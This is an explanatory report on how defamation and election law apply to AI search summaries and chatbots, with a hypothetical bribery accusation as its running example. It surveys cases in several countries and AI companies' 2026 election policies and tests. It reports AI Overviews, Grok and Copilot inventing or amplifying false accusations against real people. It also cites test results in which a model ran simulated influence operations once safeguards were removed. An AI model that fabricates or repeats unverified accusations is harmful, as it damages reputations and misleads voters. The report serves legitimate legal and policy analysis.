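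Durkin did not decide whether a disclaimer would protect Google. The company says every overview carries a warning about mistakes, but Keene's lawyer ran test searches and says he saw none. Adams also put off that question.

Keene says that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologized. On October 14, 2026, he filed an amended complaint alleging that the errors had continued into September, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The blog reported the filing the next day and found no response from Google in the record. It also reports that Keene, as a limited public figure, has to prove actual malice.

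If Keene's account is correct, his best evidence is a June 2026 overview that repeated the life sentence about a year after he first objected to it. Other new overviews made different claims, such as that he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin". It is harder to argue that Google knew this description was false because he had complained about the false life sentence. After a company blocks one claim, its model may write a related one the next day.

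Notice would help Holt much less if the summary had accurately repeated an unverified claim. Starbuck and Keene could point to missing sources or a Wikipedia page that anyone could read. Twelve hours after the video, Holt has only her denial, and courts have recognized that accused people routinely deny accusations. Her complaint would be stronger once she had evidence, as James Talarico did after Lead Stories reached the real former student.

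Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely said the state attorney general had sued the company, and that the pages the overview cited contained no such claim. According to the complaint, one customer canceled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had published. Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh calls the case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones because the company does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business.

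Google tried to move that case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. The ruling did not address whether the overview was defamatory.

### Why "reportedly" gives little protection

Under the republication rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source or call the claim a rumor. If a summary says "Holt reportedly took a bribe", a court will ask whether she took one, not whether there were reports. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes a 2023 passage in which Volokh makes the same point about AI. He argues that even if users trust a chatbot no more than they trust gossip, gossip can damage someone and give them grounds to sue.

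The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A sports columnist had implied that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach in Ohio, lied under oath, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Court said that "In my opinion" does not protect a sentence that implies a provably false fact. "Reportedly" expresses uncertainty about a source rather than an opinion, but it has a similar effect, because readers still learn that Holt may have taken a bribe, which can be proved or disproved in court.

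Under the republication rule, Holt would still have to prove actual malice, meaning that someone at the company knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it. Her lawyers might present the word "unverified" as an admission of doubt, while the company could say that it had described the evidence honestly. Including Holt's denial in the summary would help the company, since many courts treat a fair account of both sides as a sign of good faith.

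### Reporting an accusation without adopting it

Two privileges let a publisher repeat some accusations that turn out to be false. The fair report privilege, the better established of the two, covers accurate and fair accounts of official proceedings and records. Its details vary by state, and some courts require the publisher to make clear that the information comes from an official source.

This privilege would not protect a summary about Holt in the first twelve hours, because the accusation appears only in a video. If prosecutors later charged her, a summary could safely say "Prosecutors charged Holt with bribery on Tuesday", with a link to the charging document. Saying that she took a bribe, or that a court had convicted her, would go beyond the record. To qualify for this protection, a system has to state the stage of the case correctly and keep the attribution when it shortens the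 text. Chatbots have had trouble with both. ChatGPT's claim that Brian Hood had gone to prison would not have qualified, even if it had cited the court file in the bribery case.

The neutral reportage privilege protects reporting on some accusations made outside official records. It comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a case about a New York Times article that reported the Audubon Society's charge that certain scientists were paid to lie about the pesticide DDT. A federal appeals court in New York held that the newspaper could accurately report serious charges by a "responsible, prominent organization" against public figures, regardless of the reporter's private views about the charges. The article had to be neutral, and it included the scientists' responses.

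Even an accurate summary of the video about Holt would fall outside the privilege, because an anonymous account on X is neither responsible nor prominent. A statement from her opponent comes closer to qualifying, but the summary would have to name the opponent, repeat the charge without strengthening it, include Holt's response and avoid taking sides. "Holt sold her vote" would not qualify because it leaves out the opponent.

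Many courts don't accept the neutral reportage privilege, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), where a newspaper had reported a council member's insinuations that local officials were child molesters. A search engine operates in every state, so a company can't safely base its election policy on this privilege.

### Section 230

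Search companies have long had a much stronger defense for other people's words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not apply if the service helped create or develop the information. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains.

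Ordinary search results usually pass this test. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued Google, claiming that its results wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court ruled for Google because it had made only small automatic changes to other people's text. The best argument for extending this protection to AI summaries is that they also consist of material from elsewhere. The software responds to a user's question, applies the same process to every subject and arranges words according to patterns in text that other people wrote. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines' autocomplete suggestions on similar grounds.

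The argument against Section 230 protection is that a language model composes new sentences. If none of the ten pages about Holt mentions $40,000, the figure could not have come from another "information content provider", as the statute puts it. Even when every fact comes from one of the pages, the model may combine them in a new way. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

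An AI search summary has a weaker claim to protection from liability when it invents a fact or drops the attribution from an accusation, because in both cases the software adds what makes the sentence defamatory. A word-for-word quotation from a post is closer to a search snippet and has a better claim. Most AI search summaries fall in between because they paraphrase. A court would probably have to compare the summary's sentence with the source page to determine who contributed the harmful part.

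Courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when plaintiffs say that AI tools contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). For example, *Bouck v. Meta* went forward on the theory that a platform could become a creator of unlawful content through its AI tools. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true and that its ruling does not bind other courts.

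In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states also ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 immunity. Sophia Cope (2026) criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* for exposing services to long and expensive lawsuits before they can win. A search company in that region therefore can't assume that Section 230 will end a case quickly, even if its argument is good. Google's motion in *Starbuck* did not rely on Section 230.

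### Which designs carry less legal risk

Showing only links is the safest choice for the company, because it keeps its strongest claim to Section 230 protection and writes nothing that Holt could sue over. If the company does show a summary, it can reduce its risk by first checking each accusation against the cited page. The false statements that Keene and Wolf River describe would have failed that check. The company can also reduce its risk by quoting official records exactly and by running a complaint system that can block a false claim within hours, however the claim is worded.

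However, a company might be tempted to make complaining difficult, because once the right employee has read a precise complaint, the company can no longer say that nobody knew. *Harte-Hanks* suggests that deliberately avoiding the truth is also risky. None of these courts has said how quickly a company must act, which could matter a great deal on the weekend before an election.

Courts have only partly settled whether an AI system's output can be defamatory. Google assumed for its motion in *Starbuck* that it can, so Adams did not have to decide. Courts also have not decided whether the standard warning on an AI Overview protects the company.

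Defamation law does much less for voters than for the people they ask about. Suppose Holt did take the bribe, and a summary told voters that the accusation was false. Her opponent might lose the election as a result, but neither he nor any voter could sue for defamation unless the summary had also said something false and damaging about them. A company that considered only its legal risk would therefore have good reason to leave out a true accusation and almost none to include it.

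## Defamation and election law outside the United States

Ana Holt would have a better case in Germany, England or Canada than in the United States. None of the three requires a candidate to prove actual malice, and the publisher usually has to prove that a damaging accusation is true, rather than the candidate having to prove it false. No search company could do that twelve hours after an anonymous video appeared. As in the United States, it is still unclear whether a company counts as the publisher of text that its software wrote, although German courts have gone furthest in answering that question.

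### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to its name, and on January 20, 2026, that search produced an AI Overview beginning with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid and kept changing its name. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A second overview six days later mentioned invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed phone calls.

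The publishing house sued together with its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. They submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with two other companies named in the overviews, and Google offered no evidence of one. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it mentioned neither publisher.

Their lawyers had emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on February 10. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

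On May 28 the court ruled mostly for the publishers. Google had relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's highest civil court, under which a search engine has to act on ordinary results only after someone points out an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) held that this rule did not apply to AI Overviews, which the court treated as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question in new words, arranged the material under their own headings and gave advice. Above all, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked results. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence how it worked.

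The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made these claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The 2018 decision had protected search engines partly because people cannot use the internet without them, but people can manage without AI Overviews. Although Google cannot easily investigate what a stranger has written on a website, it can compare its own summary with the pages it summarizes.

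Google argued that the links showed readers the sources, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a publisher is still responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link. They also noted that these overviews contained no notice that they might be unreliable, so they did not decide whether a clear warning in the text would have helped.

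The order, which is not limited to Germany, prohibits Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond in the form the overviews presented them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google pointed out that newer overviews no longer contained the claims and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The judges considered this insufficient because the old text could return and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent that.

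The judges rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they had not. The second concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means. The judges said the overviews did not contain that statement, although the first overview reproduced in the judgment ends with very similar words.

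The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a trial court. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said on June 12 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No decision on an appeal is known.

The ruling could also help Holt if a summary had accurately repeated what other people wrote about her. Some of the claims about the publishers may have come from real customer reviews, but the judges still held Google responsible because it had turned the reviews into statements of its own. They also did not accept reviews by unknown users as evidence that the claims were true, and six reposts of an anonymous video would be no better as evidence. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The publishers had complained, so the question did not affect the result.

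### Other cases in Germany and Canada

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop spreading a false claim made by its chatbot Grok. In August, Grok had told a user on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence, so the court treated the claim as untrue (LG Hamburg, 2025).

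The court found that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account, so it made no difference that an AI had written the post. The court also thought users would give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. That reasoning could count against any company that advertises its summaries as reliable. AI Overviews differ from Grok's posts, however, because each one appears to one person at a time, while Grok posts in public under its own name.

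In Hamburg, the association's denial was enough because the accusation was damaging and xAI did not try to prove it. Holt's own denial would therefore count for more in Germany than in America.

A more recent case resembles the mix-up between Holt and the convicted Anna Holt. In August 2026 a German doctor learned that Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He complained the same day, but Google declined to act. On September 24 the Aachen Regional Court prohibited three versions of the text. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the court followed the Munich ruling and found that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

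The Aachen order came 27 days after the first complaint, and the Munich ruling took 115 days. German courts can move faster in urgent cases, sometimes without a hearing, but a candidate whose election is three days away still has little time to collect screenshots and a sworn statement.

In June, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case brought by a perfume maker, which had complained that Google's AI answers recommended cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the perfume maker's trademarks for its own advertising. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the answers largely stayed within the search results and linked each statement to one of them. This suggests that keeping close to the sources may help a search company. But trademark law concerns the use of a brand in trade, so the ruling offers little guidance on false accusations of a crime.

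In 2026, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario over an AI Overview that, he says, falsely described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia had canceled his concert in December 2025 after seeing such a claim. He has not yet proved his allegations in court.

Canada's Supreme Court rejected the actual malice rule in *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995), so MacIsaac does not have to meet the standard that defeats many American plaintiffs. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the same court held that linking to a defamatory page does not by itself count as publishing its contents. A search engine that showed only links about Holt would therefore run little risk in Ontario. A case like MacIsaac's could settle whether a generated summary of the linked pages counts as publication by the search company.

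### Repeating an accusation in England

English lawyers call the republication rule the repetition rule. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin explained that a publisher cannot escape liability by adding "it is rumoured that". To defend "Holt reportedly took a bribe" as true, the company would have to prove that she took one.

Softer wording can change what the company has to prove. English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. "Holt faces questions over an alleged bribe" might mean only the last of these. Even then, the company would generally have to point to something in Holt's own conduct that justified an investigation, because the accusation alone would not be enough. Holt would have to show that the summary caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her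 reputation, which may be difficult if few voters saw it.

Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 offers a defense that does not depend on truth. The statement must concern a matter of public interest, and the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A bribery accusation against a candidate easily meets the first condition. The second is hard to apply to an AI search summary because nobody at the company publishing it has read the summary or formed a belief about it. Google might argue that its belief in the feature as a whole should count, but the section refers to the specific statement.

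If a publisher accurately and impartially reports a dispute involving the claimant, the court must ignore the publisher's failure to check whether the accusations were true. The magazine *Searchlight* won *Roberts v Gable* (2007) with an earlier version of this defense. It had reported, without taking a side, accusations of theft between feuding factions of the far-right British National Party.

As with the American neutral reportage privilege, a summary about Holt might qualify for protection if it impartially reported an accusation by her opponent and her response. A summary of an anonymous video would have a weaker case, because it is doubtful whether a candidate and an unknown account are in a dispute.

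A publisher can also lose the defense after publication. In *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023), a journalist was entitled to publish a talk about the businessman Arron Banks when she gave it, but the Court of Appeal held her liable for its continued publication after official findings removed her grounds for the claim. A search company that kept generating the accusation after a fact-check cleared Holt would face the same problem, probably within days.

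All of this assumes that the company is a publisher. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), an English judge held that Google did not publish the snippets in its search results, because software produced them without any human input. A company would cite that case. Holt's lawyers would answer, as the Munich judges reasoned, that a summary replaces somebody else's words instead of copying them as a snippet does. This distinction remains untested in England.

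### Reporting a suspicion in Germany

German law lets journalists report an unproven accusation under its rules on suspicion reporting. They need a minimum of evidence that the accusation is true, and the matter must be serious enough for the public to have a real interest in it. The report must be balanced and must not treat the accused person as guilty. Journalists must normally ask that person for a response before publishing. If they meet these conditions, they are not liable merely because the suspicion later turns out to be wrong.

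A summary about Holt would meet the public interest condition because voters have good reason to care whether a candidate took a bribe. It could also be balanced if the model left out words such as "scandal", made clear that nobody had confirmed the accusation, and gave Holt's denial the same prominence as the accusation.

The minimum evidence requirement is a much bigger obstacle. More serious accusations require more evidence, and the ten pages contain none. Germany's highest civil court has held that the opening of a criminal investigation is not enough alone, so the summary could fail this test even after prosecutors began investigating the claim.

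Holt also has a right to respond. In February 2026, the Augsburg Regional Court upheld an injunction in a case where the subject had no chance to comment (LG Augsburg, 2026). A newspaper can call Holt for comment, but a search engine writes its answer in seconds, too quickly to ask her. It could quote a denial from one of her campaign's pages, and a German judge might accept that if the denial addressed the same accusation. A general statement that Holt has always been honest would be much weaker. A company could let candidates submit responses in advance, but those responses could not address accusations that had not yet been made.

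It is also unclear whether a search company could use these rules at all. The Augsburg court defined the press broadly enough to include journalistic content in digital publications that serve the same function. Software that summarizes ten pages without an editor fits that description poorly. The Munich judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the opinions in the overview came from an algorithm and mainly served Google's business.

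On the evidence available twelve hours after the video, even a carefully attributed summary of the accusation would probably be unlawful in Germany. Adding the source and the denial would make the summary balanced but would not supply any evidence. The rule protects Holt well if she is innocent. If she did take the bribe, voters might learn about it from a local reporter who had found documents, but a search summary based only on the video could not lawfully include it.

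### False statements about candidates

Some election laws protect the vote more directly than defamation law does. In the United Kingdom, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offense to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result. The publisher has a defense if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it.

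In the best-known recent case, Labour member of parliament Phil Woolas won his seat by 103 votes in 2010 after his campaign falsely claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, was courting the support of violent extremists. An election court canceled the result and barred Woolas from the House of Commons for three years. Judges later overturned one of the findings against him but left the cancellation and the ban in place.

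An accusation of bribery would count as a statement about Holt's personal conduct. If it was false, section 106 could apply to the person who posted the video and to an opponent who repeated it without good grounds. The section is harder to apply to a search company, because the company would have to publish the summary for the purpose of affecting her election, and a general wish to answer questions is not such a purpose. It might apply if employees had deliberately adjusted the system to harm her, but no court appears to have applied it to an AI search summary.

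The section is still useful to candidates because it lets a court order someone, before any trial, to stop repeating the statement if there is initial proof that it is false. English judges usually refuse such orders in defamation cases when the publisher promises to prove the statement true. Holt could try to get an order against a search company, but she would first have to deal with the same question of purpose.

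Canada has a more specific law. During an election period, section 91 of the Canada Elections Act prohibits anyone from knowingly publishing a false statement that a candidate has broken certain laws or is under investigation for doing so, if they intend to affect the result. "Holt is under investigation", linked to a news story that says no such thing, is that kind of statement. An Ontario court struck down an earlier version of the law in 2021 because it could punish honest mistakes, and Parliament then put the word "knowing" back. A company whose model had invented the investigation would rarely know the statement was false before someone complained, and the law's application to generated text is untested.

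### Brazil's rules for October 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court decides cases and also writes detailed regulations, including new rules on AI issued before the general election of October 4, 2026. The rules forbid AI providers from recommending candidates, even when a user asks. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, they also ban new AI-generated content that alters a candidate's image or voice.

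The first of these rules clearly applies to chatbots and AI search summaries, so they should not name a candidate when a voter asks whom to choose. A summary of an accusation is different because it gives information without telling anyone how to vote, though it may change more votes than a recommendation would. A summary would probably break the rule if it added that the accusation made Holt's opponent the safer choice.

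The 72-hour ban would cover a fake video like the one about James Talarico, but it doesn't seem to cover a written summary of the video. Reporters have the least time to check claims during that period.

Brazil's earlier rules, from 2024, prohibit fabricated or manipulated content in campaign material if it spreads plainly untrue facts that could harm the election. They also require online services that carry political content to act against the spread of such falsehoods. An AI search summary is not campaign material, so the first rule may not apply to it. The second fits a search engine better. But the accusation against Holt is unverified, and twelve hours after the video nobody could call it plainly untrue. How Brazilian judges would treat a summary that repeated the accusation is untested.

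### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest search engines to assess the risks they create for elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them, even if no candidate has complained. This duty applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated, including Google Search and Bing. The Commission can fine a company that violates this duty up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

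The duty covers generated summaries in a designated search engine. In March 2024 the Commission published election guidelines recommending that companies base AI-generated answers on trustworthy sources where possible, make sure that citations do not misrepresent the cited page, warn users about possible errors and test their systems before an election. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them has to show that its own measures work equally well.

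Two months later the Commission legally required Microsoft to provide information about the election risks of generative AI in Bing, including false answers. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had already found that Bing's generative AI invented controversies about Swiss and German politicians. In December 2024 the Commission also opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania's courts annulled a presidential vote. The Commission has therefore used the duty, but whether a company breaches it by mishandling unverified claims in search summaries remains untested.

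The DSA also limits when online services are liable for content that others provide. Google could not use that protection in the Munich case because the judges considered the overview Google's own content. A candidate can thus win an injunction against a company over one sentence, and the Commission can separately require the company to explain how its whole system handles elections.

The second duty would matter to Holt mostly before the video appears. A company that had tested its software on new accusations might have noticed that the software counted six reposts as six sources. Once the accusation is spreading, a Commission investigation would take months, and the DSA does not prescribe what a summary must say in the meantime.

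## What the companies promised for the 2026 elections

The law seldom settles in advance what a summary may say about Ana Holt, so a lot depends on the rules AI companies set for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all announced plans for the 2026 elections. The plans cover polling places, vote counts and fake images in some detail but contain very little about accusations against candidates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't explain in their election policies what their products do when nobody has confirmed or refuted an accusation. Microsoft comes closest to explaining this, with a warning on its page for voters.

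Pressure from Washington may partly explain the emphasis on fake images. In March, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to 17 companies, including these four, asking for measures against manipulated media (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | April 24 | May 27, updated October 20 | September 9 | September 15 |
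| Voting information | Link to TurboVote; state details in Claude from October | Democracy Works | Democracy Works, state and local governments | Links to state election officials |
| Election results | In Claude from October | Associated Press | Associated Press | Refers voters to election offices |
| AI-made images | Claude does not make images | Watermarks and metadata | Watermarks and checking tools | Metadata on Copilot images |
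| Unverified accusations against candidates | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given | Warns that AI is less dependable on disputed information |
| Way to report a false summary | None described | None described | None described | Feedback button |

### Voting information and results

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all rely on Democracy Works, an American nonprofit that collects polling places, early voting sites and deadlines from election officials. According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), its data covers elections from federal to school board level in communities of more than 5,000 people. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced that Google would show this information in Search, including AI Overviews, and in the Gemini app, along with live vote counts from the Associated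 Press.

ChatGPT uses the same two suppliers and also has Associated Press counts for Brazil, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported the first version of these plans in May.

In April, Anthropic promised a banner that would send Claude's users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works website. In mid-October, it announced that Claude would give voting details for each state and up-to-date results, as Newsradio WOOD's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported. Anthropic said that about 0.51% of the consumer conversations it sampled involved elections or voting, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

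These partnerships should reduce errors that could keep someone from voting. They work because an election official decides where each polling place is and can correct a wrong address. Democracy Works' *Preventing Mis- and Disinformation* explains that the organization also supplies time-stamped citations that show users when its staff last updated an entry. But no official keeps a list of which accusations against candidates are true, so this data would not help answer a search about Holt's alleged bribe.

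### Fake images and deceptive users

Google's SynthID adds an invisible watermark to AI-generated media. People can ask Gemini, Search or Chrome whether an image was made with AI, and the software looks for the watermark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images in May and released a preview of a public checking tool. In October it began responding to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that people wouldn't mistake them for photographs.

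A watermark could expose the video about Holt if its maker used a product that adds one. A voter learns much less if the software finds no watermark, because the maker may have used a different product or removed the mark. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI warns about removal. Richardson also doesn't mention whether AI Overviews check a video for a watermark before they summarize its allegations.

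The companies' bans on deception mostly concern what users do. OpenAI forbids using its products to interfere in elections, discourage voting, or mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. It also refuses political ads. Anthropic forbids deceptive campaigns and fake content intended to influence political debate. Either company could close the account of someone who used its tools to fake a video about Holt. A voter who asks whether the video is true breaks no rule, and the bans do not determine how the AI should answer.

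Google's ban on misleading voters is narrower. Richardson describes it as covering content about "democratic processes", such as how, when and where to vote. A false bribery accusation would probably fall outside this ban because it misleads voters about a person.

### The nearest wording on accusations

Google's closest commitment is a general promise to take seriously its responsibility to provide "high quality, trustworthy information". It also offers Backstory, a tool for checking where content came from and whether anyone has edited it. The tool could help a voter who has seen the video about Holt, but a voter who has read only the summary would have to find the video first.

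Google's restrictions on AI answers to election questions date from 2023, though Richardson doesn't mention them. In a quick test in June, Bernard found that ordinary Google Search still left out AI answers, while Gemini and AI Mode responded. Any restrictions still in place in October did not prevent the false AI Overview about James Talarico.

OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" to nudge users in a particular direction. It is unclear how this applies to Holt. The video's existence is a relevant fact, so leaving it out of a summary might count as concealment. But the bribe has not been confirmed, and mentioning it could push voters away from her. OpenAI also says ChatGPT's answers about breaking news have improved since 2024, but gives no figures.

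Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company wants Claude to "share the facts" and refer people to reliable sources when needed. It also says Claude can make mistakes and advises people to check anything important with official sources. That is good advice about a registration deadline, but a voter could not learn from any official source whether Holt took a bribe.

Microsoft announced its plans in a September 15 post by Ginny Badanes, who manages its Tech for Society team. The company's advice to voters is on a separate page. *AI literacy for voters* warns that AI can be "less dependable for information that is changing quickly, highly local, or disputed". An accusation like the one against Holt fits at least two of these descriptions. The warning is more candid than anything in the other companies' policies, but it only helps voters who have read the page.

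The page is part of a campaign called "Check. Recheck. Vote.", which asks people to open the sources behind an AI answer and compare them with other credible ones (Microsoft, 2026). A voter who opened six links about Holt would find that they all supported the summary, because they all repost the video. Microsoft also suggests asking who published the information, which would be more useful here.

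Microsoft also tells voters, "If you cannot verify political content, do not share it." Copilot did not follow that advice in October, when it passed on the accusation against Talarico. Answering a question differs from sharing content, since someone who asks Copilot about an accusation has often heard it already. Still, Copilot's answer gave the accusation support that an anonymous post did not have.

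### Meta, xAI and Perplexity

When Bernard compared the companies in June, Meta had published an election statement about influence campaigns, account security and labels on AI-generated ads. The statement did not describe any safeguards for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The rules for Llama, Meta's downloadable models, prohibit people from using them to create or promote disinformation, but this is again a rule for users.

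Bernard found no clear election policy from xAI and cited a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Brazil's 2026 election rules forbid chatbots from endorsing candidates.

Perplexity prohibits using its product for political campaigns. In 2024 it went further than its competitors in providing election information by opening an election hub with AI-generated summaries of candidates. Reporters at The Verge found mistakes in the profiles, and some summaries did not mention that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had left the presidential race. Perplexity eventually fixed many of the errors, according to *Voter's Helper*. The hub was not active in June 2026. Any of the three companies may have published more before November, as Google and Microsoft did.

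### What the published tests measure

Anthropic published the most detailed test results. They cover Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

| What Anthropic tested | What counted as success | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests | Declining the harmful ones and helping with the others | 100% | 99.8% |
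| Simulated influence operations over several messages | An appropriate response | 94% | 90% |
| Prompts from across the political spectrum | Consistent, thoughtful and impartial treatment | 95% | 96% |
| More than 600 prompts about the midterms | Starting a web search | 92% | 95% |

Anthropic says its election tests include questions about candidates, but none of these scores measures how often Claude's answers about candidates were accurate. The 600 requests test whether Claude follows Anthropic's rules for users. The harmful requests include attempts to make Claude write election misinformation, and the legitimate ones include requests for campaign material. Sonnet mishandled about one of the 600. "Did Ana Holt take a bribe?" would be a legitimate request, so Claude could pass by answering it, even if the answer was false.

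The simulated influence operations are more relevant to people who might attack Holt than to voters who ask about her. In these tests, a simulated user tries over several messages to get help with fake personas or invented content. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation without human guidance. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Opus 4.7 and a more restricted model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks without them.

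The web search test used over 200 questions, such as "Who are the candidates running in the 2026 US midterm elections?", each worded in three ways. Claude should usually search the web to answer questions like this. Anthropic concluded that Claude consistently directs people who ask about the midterms to current information. But the test does not measure how Claude uses the pages it finds. Claude did poorly on voting questions in IFPG's October study, although the researchers may have tested different models.

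For a new accusation, searching could even make the answer worse. Without searching, a model may say that it has no information about the video of Holt. If it searches, it finds six reposts and an opponent's statement, and then needs a way to judge them. A test that only counts searches doesn't measure whether the model can do this.

Anthropic's test of political bias compares how Claude treats requests from opposing political positions. Claude would score poorly if it defended one side at length and gave the other a single sentence. This is a reasonable way to test answers about taxes or immigration, but a model that repeated false accusations against Democrats as readily as those against Republicans could get a perfect score.

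Trying to be balanced can also make a factual answer worse. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld the result. The testers judged the answer misleading.

OpenAI's election policy mentions the company's own bias test but doesn't describe it. When OpenAI introduced the test in October 2025, it said it had asked its models about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. The test looked for five kinds of bias: giving a personal political opinion, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than earlier models. An answer could avoid all five kinds of bias and still present an unverified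 claim, such as that Holt took a bribe, as fact.

Both companies count refusals to discuss political topics as a sign of bias, which Bernard finds hard to justify. This could discourage companies from having their chatbots decline to answer. If a company's bias test included questions about new accusations, a chatbot that declined to answer them would score lower, even if declining was the more careful choice.

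According to its August note on Copilot (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft tests Copilot for "ungrounded" content, meaning statements that its sources do not support. People or language models score the answers. Of the tests the four companies describe, this one comes closest to the problem, and it should catch an invented detail such as the $40,000 bribe. But it could easily miss "Holt took a bribe", because six of the ten pages contain that claim.

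Companies could test for this directly. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies disinformation, assessed six leading models on four measures, including how well they dealt with contested or unverified claims that users brought up. The report is largely about how elections are run, but a company could use the same approach for accusations against candidates.

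### Getting a false summary corrected

Google's election policy lets candidates ask YouTube to take down AI-generated imagery of themselves and ask Search to remove certain personal information. Neither option covers a false sentence in an AI Overview. The YouTube option would not have helped Talarico even if the fake videos had been on YouTube, because they showed an impersonation of his former student, not of him.

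Microsoft asks anyone who gets incorrect election information to use the product's feedback or reporting feature. Its operations teams review what people submit through Copilot. But on its voter page, Microsoft describes feedback only as a way to identify problems and improve future answers. It doesn't commit there to correcting a particular answer or give a deadline, and candidates have to use the same button as everyone else. In their election policies, OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe any way for a candidate to get a false answer corrected.

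Candidates can still complain through a company's general or legal channels, but these can be slow, as the Munich publishers found. The fake videos about Talarico came only two weeks before election day.

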